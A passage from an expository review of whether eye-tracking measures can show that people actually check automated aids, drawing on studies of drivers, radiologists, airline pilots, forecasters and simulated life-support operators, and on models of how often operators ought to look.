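The glances in this experiment are unusually easy to interpret because each one interrupted demanding work, so the driver had a reason to make it. A driver with nothing else to do may watch the road for half an hour out of habit, and those looks would be much weaker evidence of either trust or checking. Hergeth and colleagues suggested that researchers might be able to infer a driver's trust from gaze alone if the method were refined further.

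### Why trust and looking often fail to match

That suggestion now seems optimistic, because later studies do not all find that people with more trust look less. Small studies would disagree even if the relation were real. For example, if 22 small studies compared trust with looking, half might find the expected negative relation and half might find none.

An even split is roughly what small studies would find if trust and looking had a real but modest negative correlation. If the true correlation were −0.3, a study with 35 participants, like that of Hergeth and colleagues, would have only about a 42% chance of detecting it. If trust and looking were unrelated, a study using the usual threshold for statistical significance would find a significant negative correlation about once in forty attempts, so 22 studies would probably produce one such result or none.

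That calculation could overstate the relation between trust and looking for two reasons. Studies with positive results are easier to publish, and a study that tests several gaze measures in several areas has several chances to find a correlation by accident. If there were no relation, it would take about 440 studies with one test each to produce eleven negative correlations by chance, so unpublished failures are unlikely to explain the whole split, though they could still make the relation look stronger than it is. Even with a correlation of −0.3, trust would account for only 9% of the variation in looking between people, which is far too little to infer an individual's trust from a gaze record.

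Some of the disagreement among real studies probably comes from how their questionnaires measure trust. Sato, Inman and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention*, combined three experiments in which people supervised an automated system-monitoring task. They separated trust in the system's performance from trust based on its process (how it works) and its purpose (what its designers meant it to do). People with more performance-based trust looked at the automated task less often, but the other two kinds of trust showed no such relation. A person can believe that an alarm is well designed and well intended and still think that it misses too much. A questionnaire that adds all three kinds of trust together would therefore weaken the measured link between trust and looking.

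The choice of area can even reverse the correlation between trust and monitoring, so two studies can report opposite results when their drivers behaved in the same way. Cai, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Shifts in Driver Attention and Trust Across Manual and Autonomous Driving*, recorded 34 people in a simulated car that drove itself but sometimes required them to take over. Drivers with more trust made more and longer fixations on the displays inside the car, and reached them sooner, especially the areas on a tablet. If looks at these displays count as monitoring, drivers with more trust could appear to monitor more. But while they look at the displays, they aren't looking at the road, which provides much of the raw data for judging whether the car is driving safely. Cai and colleagues suggest that very high trust may reduce attention to the interfaces that matter most for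 monitoring.

How often people look at the raw data also depends on the task. Looking takes little effort when the data are beside the recommendation and nothing else is happening, so even a trusting person may do it, while a distrustful person under a heavy load may be unable to. In an experiment on people judging an AI's classifications, Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau (2026), in *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction*, found that visual attention depended on how hard the items were to categorise, not on whether the AI had classified them correctly. They see limited potential in visual attention as an indicator of appropriate trust. Their result also makes it harder to count looks as checks, because a person may look longer at a difficult item without becoming more suspicious of a wrong answer.

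Finally, some experiments contain too little variation to reveal a relation. If an aid works almost perfectly, nearly everyone may rate it highly, which leaves few distrustful people for comparison. The same applies to changes over time. Sato, Chancey and Yamani (2025), in *Automation to Autonomy*, found that neither trust nor the allocation of visual attention changed, in contrast to the drivers whose trust rose as their monitoring fell. When both stay level, a study cannot show whether a change in one would change the other.

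More basically, defenders of the gaze measure reply that trust is an attitude and verification is behaviour, so the two can differ for ordinary reasons. A doctor who trusts the software completely may open every film because the clinic's rules require it, and one who distrusts it may skip the film because forty patients are waiting. In both cases the gaze record would correctly describe the checking, or at least the looking that checking requires, while a trust questionnaire would suggest the opposite. A weak correlation with trust is therefore a poor reason to reject gaze as a measure of checking.

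Anyone who accepts this reply can no longer count the studies with a negative correlation as proof that gaze measures checking. Hergeth and colleagues' result becomes evidence about who tends to monitor rather than a validation of the measure. The case for the measure then depends more on experiments like Metzger and Parasuraman's, in which the aid is wrong and researchers can see whether people who looked less also missed more.

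## The view that looks must be judged against what the task requires

Even if people who looked less at the raw data also missed more problems, they did not necessarily look too little. Someone with several jobs to do cannot watch every display all the time, and a problem can pass unseen between looks. The human-factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed problem does not prove complacency, because even the best possible schedule of looks misses some problems. A low rate of looking does not prove it either, because a reliable system may need few looks. Researchers therefore have to work out how often a person should look before they can call anyone complacent.

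Moray later distinguished complacent monitoring, which falls below the best rate, from "eutectic" monitoring, which matches it, and "sceptical" monitoring, which exceeds it. Sceptical monitoring is also a fault because it takes time from other tasks. Moray and Inagaki also objected to the blame implied by the word "complacent", writing that such behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design" (quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance).

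### How fast the display changes

The oldest standard comes from John Senders, who studied how people watch instruments, and it uses a theorem from signal processing. If a reading fluctuates no faster than *W* cycles a second (its bandwidth), an observer who samples it 2*W* times a second can reconstruct its whole course. A gauge with a bandwidth of 0.05 Hz takes at least 20 seconds to complete a cycle, so an observer needs to look at it every 10 seconds. Watching ten such gauges would take one look every second, which leaves little time for anything else.

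Senders had five people watch six dials whose pointers moved at different speeds. *Visual sampling processes revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) recounts that the rate of glances at a dial rose in a straight line with its bandwidth. This shows that people adapt to the speed of a display, but not that they look often enough, since someone who made half the required looks at every dial would also produce a straight line. *On Senders's models of visual sampling behavior* (Eisma, Hancock and de Winter) describes several models of this relationship, including one in which people look at regular intervals and one in which their looks are partly random.

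The standard also assumes that the observer needs to follow the whole signal. An operator who only has to notice when a pressure exceeds a limit can look less often while the pressure is far below it, and should look more often as it approaches. Senders did not record the pointers' positions in step with the eye movements, so his experiment could not show whether people adjusted their looking in this way. The standard does not apply to an X-ray or a cited article, which stays the same however long the reader waits, so it is more useful to ask which parts the reader needs to see than how often.

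### Expectation and value

Bandwidth takes no account of importance. A fast-moving dial may matter less than a slow one that warns of an engine fire. The SEEV model, which Christopher Wickens and colleagues developed, adds importance and two other influences. Its name stands for salience (how strongly something catches the eye), effort (how hard it is to move attention there), expectancy (how likely it is to offer new information) and value (how much that information matters). In a simple version, the pull of an area on attention is

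*A* = *s* × salience − *f* × effort + *x* × expectancy + *v* × value

where *s*, *f*, *x* and *v* are weights. Dividing one area's pull by the total for all areas gives its predicted share of looks.

Wickens, Sebok and colleagues compared the model's predictions with the gaze of pilots in a realistic simulation of an automated Boeing 747 cockpit. The predicted and actual distributions of attention correlated at 0.85. The model describes pilots' gaze well, but that doesn't make it a standard for where they should look. If every pilot neglected a dull gauge in the corner, a model that predicted the neglect would fit well.

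Expectancy and value are closer to a standard for judging looks, because they concern how useful a look is. Salience is not a good reason to look at one gauge rather than another. Effort is harder to classify, because a long turn of the head takes time the pilot could use elsewhere.

Expectancy is low for an aid that almost never fails, because people have little reason to expect anything new when they check it. Only the value of catching a failure can then justify the look. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) attribute many aircraft accidents partly to pilots not noticing an inconspicuous, unexpected event away from the centre of their gaze. They tested an extended version of the SEEV model against 25 studies of such misses.

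### When a check pays for itself

A simple calculation puts a price on the value of a look. Suppose that an aid is wrong in a proportion *p* of cases, that a check takes *c* seconds and finds a proportion *d* of the errors, and that an uncaught error costs as much as *L* seconds of the person's time. On average, a check saves *p* × *d* × *L* seconds, so it pays when

*L* > *c* / (*p* × *d*)

If the aid is wrong in 2% of cases and a five-second check always finds the error, checking pays when an uncaught error costs more than 5 / 0.02 = 250 seconds. Other values change the threshold a great deal:

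| Aid wrong in | Errors a check finds | A 5-second check pays if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of cases | 100% | 50 seconds |
| 2% | 100% | 250 seconds |
| 2% | 50% | 500 seconds |
| 0.1% | 100% | 5,000 seconds (83 minutes) |
| 0.1% | 50% | 10,000 seconds (nearly 3 hours) |

The fewer errors people would recognise, the less they gain by looking, so an unskilled user may have better reason to skip the check than an expert. Checks can also do harm, because people sometimes overrule an aid that was right. Suppose that in the 2% example, checking leads people to overrule the aid in 1% of the cases where it is correct, and each wrong overruling loses 250 seconds. The average loss is then about 2.5 seconds per check, which raises the threshold from 250 to about 370 seconds.

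In the Singapore clinic's test, 8.7% of the "normal" labels were wrong. If a family doctor took 30 seconds to examine each film labelled normal and recognised half of the errors, the doctor would spend about 11 and a half minutes of checking per error caught. If only 1% of the labels were wrong, the figure would be 100 minutes. Checking is worthwhile only if catching an error justifies that time. A radiologist at the clinic reads the film by the next day, so an error the doctor misses mainly causes a day's delay and a call to the patient. Under the British proposal to let software issue normal reports alone, a missed error could leave a cancer undetected. A ten-second glance that might be reasonable in Singapore could therefore be reckless under the British proposal.

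If all cases are alike, the best policy under this calculation is to check either every case or none. A person who never looks at the raw data could then be behaving optimally, but would not find out if the aid got worse. Checking a random tenth of the cases takes half a second per case on average. Over 1,000 cases, those checks would find about two errors if the aid were wrong 2% of the time and about ten if its error rate had risen to 10%. Occasional checks can therefore be worthwhile even when no single check would justify the time it takes.

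### Did operators of reliable automation look too little?

Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson tried to judge people's looks, recorded with an eye tracker, against a calculated standard of what the task required. Their paper, *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, appeared in the conference volume *Human Error, Safety and Systems Development* (2004). They repeated a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, who had inferred complacency mainly from the number of automation failures that people missed.

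Twenty-four people did three equally important tasks in a flight simulation. They used a joystick to keep an aircraft inside a rectangle, switched pumps to keep the fuel in two tanks within limits, and watched four engine gauges. Each ten-minute block contained 16 gauge malfunctions. The automation corrected most of them, and participants had 10 seconds to notice and fix each one it missed. For one group, the automation corrected 87.5% of the malfunctions in every block, which left two for the participant. For another, it corrected 56.25%, which left seven. In the remaining two groups, reliability alternated between these levels from block to block.

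The group with constantly reliable automation detected the smallest share of failures and looked at the gauges significantly less than the others. To find out whether they looked too little, Bagheri and Jamieson asked pilot participants to look at one task at fixed intervals, paced by a metronome, and measured how performance suffered as the looks became rarer. They fitted a curve to each task, with a cost of 1 for complete failure and 0 for perfect performance. Then they assumed one look a second in total and searched for the division of looks that minimised

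*C*(gauges) + *C*(aircraft) + *C*(fuel)

The best solution was to look at the gauges every 4.3 seconds, the aircraft every 1.5 seconds and the fuel every 8.5 seconds. These intervals were nearly the same for both levels of reliability.

By this standard, the group with constantly reliable automation monitored the gauges too little. But their monitoring improved from the fourth block on, and by the eighth it was comparable to the other groups'. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency did not explain the poor performance, because complacency should grow with experience of a reliable system.

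That conclusion is not entirely convincing, because if complacency means looking less than the task requires, these participants may have been complacent early on and then recovered. The calculated optimum is not enough to decide this. It assumes that people never look away from the screen, even to press a key, and Bagheri and Jamieson treat it as a reference point rather than a goal. Two of the other groups also departed significantly from the best overall strategy. The stronger evidence that these participants looked too little is that people in other groups, with the same tasks and the same screen, looked at the gauges more often.

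The finding that reliability hardly affects the best rate of looking depends on how Bagheri and Jamieson defined cost. They counted the *share* of failures missed, so missing both failures in a reliable block was as bad as missing all seven in an unreliable one. If each missed failure counts separately, reliability matters more. A failure lasts 10 seconds, so, ignoring reaction time, a look every 10 seconds catches all of them and a look every 20 seconds catches half. The slower rate saves 30 looks per block, but on average it misses one more failure with reliable automation and three and a half more with unreliable automation. If a look takes a second, the slower rate is worthwhile with reliable automation when missing a failure is less harmful than losing 30 seconds. With unreliable automation, that threshold falls to about 9 seconds.

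The choice of standard matters just as much when one person watches several automated displays. *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019) gave 96 people displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable, and they spread their looks about equally over all three. Looking equally at the displays makes sense if the aim is to catch the same share of failures on each. But if every missed failure is equally serious, people should have looked more at the 70% display, provided they could tell which it was. Participants also overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, so the chance that a check finds an error depends on the kind of error.

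### Who sets the standard?

The main objection to this approach is that it replaces an argument about complacency with one about how to weigh checking time against the harm from errors. The doctor spends time examining a film, the patient bears most of the harm from a missed tumour, and a clinic manager may be thinking of the queue, so each could defend a different rate of checking. The dispute matters less when the stakes are very high or very low. The thresholds in the table above range from under a minute to nearly three hours. The harm from a missed cancer is above all of them and the harm from a misspelt word in a private note is below all of them, so people can agree on those cases without agreeing on exact figures, but they can't do so for many ordinary errors.

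Users also rarely know how often the aid is wrong. An aid with a 2% error rate has a 36% chance of getting 50 cases in a row right. Ruling out a rate that high with 95% confidence takes about 149 cases without an error, and the user has to check every case to know that. People often settle for much less evidence. Aerossurance describes a near miss on a British railway in 2015. Track workers had walked back along a line open to trains without incident and assumed they could safely do so again after lunch. The article also reports a proposal by the safety specialist Gemma Innes-Jones to replace the label "complacency" by asking whether people perceived the risk and, if so, whether they accepted it. People who miss a risk and people who accept it may both look rarely, so researchers cannot tell them apart from a gaze record.

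Operators may be less likely to become complacent if they are told how an aid behaves. Later researchers cite Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour*, as evidence for this. Even in aviation, where researchers have studied gaze for decades, there are few agreed standards for where pilots should look. Nadine Sarter's report for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, found limited guidance on how pilots should divide their attention among cockpit displays. *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* reports that researchers have validated a few scan patterns for a small set of readings on the main flight display, but none for managing a flight as a whole.

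Defenders of the approach can reply that some displays require a minimum amount of checking, no matter how serious an error would be. In the life-support simulation of Manzey and colleagues, a participant who opened only one of the readings needed to test a diagnosis had not verified it. Similarly, nobody can verify a "normal" label on a film without looking at the film. The minimum is harder to define within an image. If radiologists cover less of an image when AI assists them, the drop is neglect only if the parts they skipped needed checking.

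A required minimum defines a complete check, but it does not establish that every case deserves one. If a clinic's rules require doctors to examine every film, a gaze record with no look at the film is enough to show a breach. Without such a rule, the record shows only that the doctor did not check, and anyone who calls that complacent still has to argue that the check was worth making.

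## The view that looking is not processing

A family doctor can follow a clinic's rule to examine every film, look straight at a tumour and still fail to recognise it, which makes a look weaker evidence of a check. Because people can also notice a warning light without looking at it, a missing look is weaker evidence of neglect.

### Missed nodules that radiologists had looked at

In 1978, Kundel, Nodine and Carmody recorded radiologists' gaze during a search of chest X-rays for lung nodules, and sorted the missed nodules into three classes. Brunyé and colleagues explain the rule, which depends on whether the gaze came within 2.8 degrees of the nodule and how long it stayed there:

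| Gaze within 2.8 degrees of the missed nodule | Class | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | Search error | about 30% |
| Less than 600 milliseconds | Recognition error | about 25% |
| More than 600 milliseconds | Decision error | about 45% |

In a search error, the reader never looks at the nodule. In a recognition error, the reader looks at it but does not pick it out from the background. In a decision error, the reader picks it out but wrongly decides that it is not a nodule.

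The radiologists had therefore looked at or near about 70% of the nodules they missed. They worked without an aid, but a doctor who checks a wrong "normal" label must also find a nodule in a film. If doctors checking such labels miss nodules in the same way, a researcher who counts every look near a nodule as a check will record a check in most of the cases the doctors get wrong.

The 600-millisecond limit is a convention based on the assumption that a reader who keeps looking at a place must have found something there to think about, but nothing in the gaze record marks the moment of recognition. Mello-Thoms and colleagues later put the limit at 1,000 milliseconds. If a reader looks at a nodule for 800 milliseconds and does not report it, that is a decision error under the 1978 limit and a recognition error under the later one. In a follow-up, the 1978 team found that looking for more than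 300 milliseconds improved decisions but not recognition, which could justify a lower limit than either. Brunyé and colleagues describe the limit as applying to single fixations, so the result also depends on the software that detects them. If the software splits a 700-millisecond fixation in half, a decision error under the 600-millisecond limit becomes a recognition error.

Changing the time limit does not affect the number of search errors, because it only moves cases between the other two classes. Martinez, Ramirez-Tamayo and colleagues (2025), in *Discrimination of Radiologists' Experience Level Using Eye-Tracking Technology and Machine Learning*, avoid the problem by using only two classes, in which the reader either never examined the affected area or examined it without recognising the disease.

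Even the simpler division depends on how close a look must be to count. From 60 cm, a radius of 2.8 degrees gives a circle nearly 6 cm across, or about 3% of a film 30 cm square. If thirty fixations landed on the film at random, there would be a 60% chance that at least one fell inside the circle. With half the radius, the chance would be 20%. Readers may therefore have looked near some nodules without seeing them sharply, and the follow-up study found better recognition when fixations were within 2 degrees. This objection applies mainly to the brief looks in the recognition class. A reader is unlikely to spend more than 600 milliseconds looking beside a nodule by accident, so the 45% in the decision class are harder to explain this way.

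### A gorilla in the lung scans

People can look directly at something large and obvious without noticing it. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of CT scans for lung nodules. The last set included a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reports that 20 of the 24 missed the gorilla, and that more than half of those 20 had looked directly at it. None of 25 people without medical training noticed it either.

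Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice a fully visible but unexpected object while attending to something else. What people notice depends partly on what they are looking for. In laboratory experiments, people who followed black shapes and ignored white ones were more likely to notice an unexpected dark grey object than a light grey one. A radiologist searching for light spots may likewise be slow to notice a dark one.

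The radiologists in the gorilla experiment had no reason to look for a gorilla, whereas a doctor who checks a "normal" label knows that the film might contain a nodule. The experiment is therefore not a fair test of verification. It is more relevant to problems outside the question the doctor is trying to answer. Hults and colleagues describe a study in which 50 radiologists marked lung nodules on CT scans. The last scan also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three radiologists failed to report the breast mass, and 15 failed to report the lymph nodes. A doctor checking whether software was right about lung nodules could easily miss a breast mass in the same way.

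Another study in their review shows how much the choice of measure matters. Forty nursing students cared for a simulated patient who was going into shock from loss of blood and fluid. The original researchers treated a look at the relevant vital signs as evidence that a student had noticed the problem. Hults and colleagues instead counted the students who looked at those signs for at least 200 milliseconds and then did nothing about the problem, and found 26 (65%). Some may have read the numbers correctly without knowing what they meant, and a gaze record cannot distinguish them from students who took nothing in.

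### Pilots who looked at the wrong mode

The same uncertainty arises with experienced professionals. In 2007, Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens published a study of twenty Boeing 747-400 pilots who each flew for an hour in a simulator. According to Mumaw (2000), in *What's it doing now?*, the route was San Francisco to Los Angeles, and the team wanted to find out why pilots sometimes lose track of what the automation is doing. They might scan the displays badly, or they might not know how the system behaves.

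Mode annunciations are short text labels on the main flight display that show the automation's current state. Sarter (2024), in *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft*, reports that the pilots spent only 2.5% of their scanning on these labels and strongly preferred raw data such as airspeed and altitude. They often didn't check the label after selecting a mode themselves, and often didn't notice when the automation changed mode on its own.

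Three times during the flight, the researchers made the display show a mode that was wrong for the situation. Each time, between 10 and 12 of the 20 pilots fixated the false label. Only one pilot noticed the error, on one of the three occasions.

These false labels did not change how the aircraft flew. A pilot who compared one with the raw data would have seen a normal flight, and may have noticed the odd label and dismissed it without comment. A mode change in the same flight did have consequences. When pilots entered a new cruising altitude, the automation switched to VNAV ALT, in which the aircraft does not begin its descent at the planned point unless the pilot takes an extra step. According to *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness*, which Mumaw co-wrote, four of the 20 pilots made sure that the aircraft was in the right mode before that point.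 Nine others looked at the VNAV ALT label and did nothing, and the remaining seven apparently never looked at it. The nine would get a higher gaze score than the seven, but all 16 left the aircraft in the wrong mode.

The nine pilots may not have taken in the letters "ALT", or they may have read them without knowing that the aircraft would stay level. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised, which fits both explanations. Tests after the flight found gaps in the pilots' knowledge of the modes, so lack of understanding was at least part of the problem. A more noticeable label would not have helped a pilot who did not know what it meant.

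Attention can also be somewhere else. The same paper cites research by Casner and Schooler on pilots whose minds wandered to a holiday or a family matter while their eyes stayed on the instruments. A pilot may also look at a display while working out a complicated radio message. Expectation can make even a deliberate check fail. Before the crash of Spanair flight 5022, a visual check of the wing flaps did not reveal that they were set incorrectly for take-off.

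### Noticing without looking

People can also attend to one place while looking at another, which psychologists call covert attention. This works best when they do not need fine detail. Pilots can use peripheral vision to see how fast the airspeed and altitude scales are moving, or to notice large movements by the other pilot. According to a handbook for instrument flying that Sarter quotes, the artificial horizon, a line that shows whether the aircraft's nose is up or down, extends so far across a modern display that pilots can follow it while looking at another instrument. An eye tracker would assign all of that time to the other instrument.

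Expert radiologists can do something similar with a whole image. *How visual search relates to visual diagnostic performance* (van der Gijp, Ravesloot and colleagues, 2016) cites studies in which experts correctly identified abnormal images within about a quarter of a second, roughly the length of one fixation. This first impression seems to guide where they look next. In studies of skeletal and chest X-rays, experts tended to fixate an abnormality within about three seconds, while novices typically took one and a half to two times as long.

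An expert may rule out large abnormalities in parts of a film they do not look at directly, so the share of an image they look at is a poor guide to how carefully they checked it. In two studies of chest X-rays, readers with more expertise covered less of the image, but in two studies of chest CT scans, readers who covered more performed better. The difference may arise because a CT scan consists of many slices, and a glance at one gives no overall impression of the others.

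### When a missing look is the stronger evidence

Eye tracking gives stronger evidence that someone did not check a small detail than that they did. People can hardly read a small number without looking at it, but a look doesn't show that they read it. The pilots, for example, may have looked at the false labels without reading them. People who first notice something out of the corner of an eye usually then look at it directly, so the gaze record still tends to include a look.

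How much stronger the evidence is depends on how often people look at the detail without checking it. The following figures are invented, but they show how the evidence changes with the kind of signal:

| Signal | People who check it and look at it | People who don't check it but look at it | A look favours "checked" by | No look favours "not checked" by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small number on a crowded display | 98% | 50% | 2 to 1 | 25 to 1 |
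| Small number in an out-of-the-way place | 98% | 5% | 20 to 1 | 48 to 1 |
| Large or moving signal | 60% | 50% | 1.2 to 1 | 1.25 to 1 |

Each ratio compares how common an observation is among users who check and users who do not. For the small number on the crowded display, the eye tracker would record no look for 50% of users who do not check it and 2% of those who do, a ratio of 25 to 1. If half of all users check the number, about 96% of those with no recorded look have not checked it, but only about 66% of those with a recorded look have checked it.

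A look at an out-of-the-way place is much more informative, because few people look there by accident. Even so, it is better evidence that someone tried to check than that they succeeded. The radiologists in the 1978 study were trying to find nodules, and they looked at or near most of the ones they missed.

Not looking at a signal is weak evidence that someone missed it if the signal is large or moving, or if the information can reach them in another way. A pilot who never fixates the artificial horizon may still know from peripheral vision that the nose is up, and may know the altitude because the other pilot has just read it aloud. Looking is also weak evidence that someone took the information in, since radiologists have looked at a gorilla in a scan without noticing it.

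### Duration, return visits and pupil size

Researchers have tried to strengthen the evidence from a look by measuring its duration as well as its location, because people need time to process what they see. The pilots' glances at the mode labels averaged 0.40 seconds, compared with 0.60 seconds for other instruments on the same display. The shorter glances could mean that the pilots processed the labels less thoroughly, but Sarter suggests that the labels may be easy to read. Sarter also notes that gazes of more than eight seconds occurred only when pilots were unsure what a label meant.

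Radiologists also look longer when they are having difficulty. Brunyé and colleagues describe a study of chest X-rays in which readers typically spent longer on places they wrongly reported as abnormal than on real abnormalities they reported correctly. A long look can therefore precede a mistaken recognition as well as a correct one. Among the studies that van der Gijp and colleagues reviewed, three found that readers with more expertise fixated the important areas for longer, and three found the opposite. An expert may look only briefly because recognition is quick, and a novice may do so because nothing seemed worth examining, so no single threshold for looking time could distinguish them.

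Return visits have similar problems. A return suggests that the viewer had some interest in a place, but it does not show that the viewer understood it. In laboratory searches, people return to targets they have already found, apparently to refresh their memory of them. In one study, novice pathologists returned to conspicuous but irrelevant parts of an image nearly three times as often as experts did.

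Pupils widen with mental effort, which gaze position does not measure. When people fixate a feature that is very hard to make out, their pupils widen within a second, so pupil size may help to identify long looks in which the viewer is struggling. A small response is harder to interpret, because the viewer may have recognized the feature easily or may not have been trying. Pupils also respond to light, so researchers have to separate the effect of an X-ray patch's difficulty from the effect of its brightness. As of their 2019 review, Brunyé and colleagues knew of only one study that had measured pupil size while people read medical images.

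Some researchers hope to find signs of processing in microsaccades, tiny involuntary eye movements during a fixation. According to Sarter, microsaccades seem to become rarer as a task gets mentally harder and more frequent when it demands close visual attention. Careful checking can be both mentally hard and visually demanding, so the two effects could cancel out. Recording microsaccades requires equipment that samples the eye's position about 1,200 times a second, roughly twenty times as often as most eye-tracking glasses do.

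A more promising approach is to test whether people's gaze changes with what is in front of them. Bertram, Helle and colleagues (2013), in *The Effect of Expertise on Eye Movement Behaviour in Medical Image Perception*, showed abdominal CT scans to radiologists, radiographers and psychology students. When a scan contained enlarged lymph nodes, the radiologists made more fixations on the relevant areas and detected the nodes better than the other groups. A fixed habit of looking at those areas would produce the same number of fixations whether or not the nodes were enlarged. Larger objects catch more fixations by chance, which could explain part of the increase, but the rest suggests that the radiologists had taken in something about the nodes.

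Researchers can apply the same idea to an aid by comparing how long people look at the raw data when its recommendation is right and when it is wrong. A person who looks longer only when the data conflict with the recommendation has probably processed something of both. Peters and colleagues found no such difference in their experiment. The comparison needs enough cases in which the aid is wrong, which take a long time to collect if the aid is reliable.

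## Whether gaze scores agree with recall, spoken reports and errors

To establish that a gaze score measures verification, researchers have to compare it with something other than gaze, such as what people remember of the raw data, what they say about their checking, or whether they catch the aid's mistakes. These are also indirect measures of verification, so when one of them disagrees with a gaze score, either could be wrong.

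### Stopping the task to ask what people saw

In a freeze probe, the researcher stops the task, hides the display and asks about what was on it. The best-known version, Mica Endsley's SAGAT (1995), tests situation awareness, which means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. A doctor who has just accepted a "normal" label might be asked whether the X-ray showed a pacemaker. A correct answer suggests that the doctor took in at least part of the X-ray.

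Recall questions have to cover information that operators cannot infer from the aid's output. If an aid reports a blocked valve, an operator who has read only that report can guess that the flow was low. Operators may also answer wrongly about a reading they did check, because they have little reason to remember the figure if they compared it with the recommendation and found nothing unusual. After the first round of questions, they may start memorising the display, which they would not do in ordinary work.

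Argyle, Gourley and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating the Relationship between Eye Movements and Situation Awareness in Weather Forecasting*, used freeze probes with 18 professional forecasters, who had an average of 19 years of experience. The forecasters looked for flash-flood risk on a screen with four maps, which showed radar images of rain, how rare such heavy rainfall was, simulated water flow, and the ratio of rainfall to the amount expected to cause flooding. An automated tool drew white outlines around areas of at least 10 square kilometres where this ratio reached 1. The outlines appeared on the water-flow map, so forecasters had to look at the ratio map to check them.

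Forecasters had up to seven minutes for each scenario, sometimes with the tool and sometimes without. They then answered questions from memory, for example by clicking on a blank map to show where conditions pointed to flooding. The researchers turned the answers into an awareness score and compared it with the gaze data from 68 usable recordings.

Forecasters made about 21% more fixations per panel when they had the tool, but their awareness was almost the same, averaging 0.34 with it and 0.33 without it. Fixation counts can therefore rise without a matching rise in awareness.

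Viewing time on the rainfall-rarity map was the only gaze score significantly related to awareness, and only just (*p* = 0.049). An extra 30 seconds on that map was associated with an awareness score about 0.06 higher, less than half the typical spread between scores. The storm that forecasters were watching could matter more, since one scenario was associated with scores 0.14 higher. Fixations on the radar map were not significantly related to awareness (*p* = 0.20), and the estimated relation was negative, although the paper's discussion lists them among the predictors.

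The one positive result is weak evidence because the researchers considered at least twelve gaze measures, three for each map. If none were related to awareness and the tests were independent, there would still be a 46% chance of at least one significant result. Argyle and colleagues point out that their result agrees with Moore and Gugerty's earlier finding that air traffic controllers with better awareness fixated on relevant areas more often.

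Even if the result holds, it is weak evidence about verification. The rainfall-rarity map showed neither the outlines nor the ratio they were based on, so forecasters who studied it were learning about the storm rather than checking the tool. A test of verification would need some wrongly drawn outlines and a question about which ones conflicted with the ratio map.

### Planting errors in the aid

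A more direct test is to plant errors in the aid's recommendations and see who notices them. If a gaze score measures verification, people with higher scores should reject more of these errors. They should not also reject more correct recommendations, because someone who rejects half of everything without looking will catch half of the errors. Skill also complicates the comparison, because a careful novice can miss an error that an expert sees at once.

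In *Misjudging the Machine*, Cho, Taylor and Unberath found the expected relation in people judging software for image-guided surgery. The software aligns a three-dimensional scan with an X-ray taken during the operation. The researchers simulated misalignments of known size and asked people with some background in medical imaging to judge how large each one was. They divided the image into patches and gave more weight to fixations on patches where the scan and the X-ray matched poorly.

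People who made more fixations on the mismatched patches, or spent longer on them, judged the misalignment more accurately. Neither entropy score was significantly related to accuracy, which is unsurprising because these scores ignore what each area contains. But only ten people contributed data, because eye tracking failed for the other twelve. The same looks can also produce a higher score on a badly misaligned image because of the weighting. If such images are easier to judge, part of the relation comes from the images rather than from how people inspected them.

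Planting an error can also change how people behave afterwards. In the second of two experiments by Manzey and colleagues, half of the 88 engineering students received a wrong diagnosis from the aid at the start of the session. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of these 44 students followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had never seen it fail. A researcher studying how people treat an aid they have always found reliable therefore gets only one usable observation per person.

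### People who opened everything and still followed wrong advice

The first experiment by Manzey and colleagues gives a reason not to rely on coverage. Forty-two students used an aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated life-support system. The researchers had told them that the aid was imperfect and that they should check it. It gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one, which 18 of the students followed. The fault was not especially hard to identify, since 13 of 14 students who worked without the aid did so.

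Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong, so they would score 100% for coverage of the required sources. Students who caught the error and students who missed it did not differ significantly on this measure.

Participants who caught the aid's error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace. Noticing the contradiction may have caused the extra time. The two groups had spent similar time per reading earlier in the session, so those earlier times did not predict who would miss the error.

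In the second experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the final wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Of the eleven students who had accepted it, six had not opened everything they needed. The other five had, but four could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, as the wrong diagnosis implied, when it had been much lower. The fifth remembered all the contradictory evidence but could not clearly explain the decision to follow the aid.

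Manzey and colleagues attribute the four cases to looking without seeing, as in inattentional blindness. The students may instead have read the figures correctly but, having accepted the diagnosis, remembered them as fitting it. The recall questions worked well for students who had clearly used the readings. Of the 77 who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only four failed to recall everything they had checked.

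This study logged mouse clicks, not gaze, so it does not show whether the students looked at the readings they opened. The students also had to record carbon dioxide levels and respond to an icon that appeared about twice a minute, so some may have opened a reading out of habit while looking elsewhere. An eye tracker could have distinguished these students from those who looked at the number but failed to take it in.

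The result still counts against gaze scores based on coverage. People can miss the contradiction even after opening every required reading, which takes a deliberate action. They can surely also miss it after fixating every required panel, since a fixation can land on a panel by accident.

### Asking people to describe their checking

Spoken reports can reveal things that neither gaze nor the decision shows, such as why a person went back to a reading. But a doctor who has to think aloud may feel obliged to justify accepting a "normal" label, and may examine the film only for that reason. The gaze record and the spoken report would then both show a check that the doctor would not have made in ordinary work.

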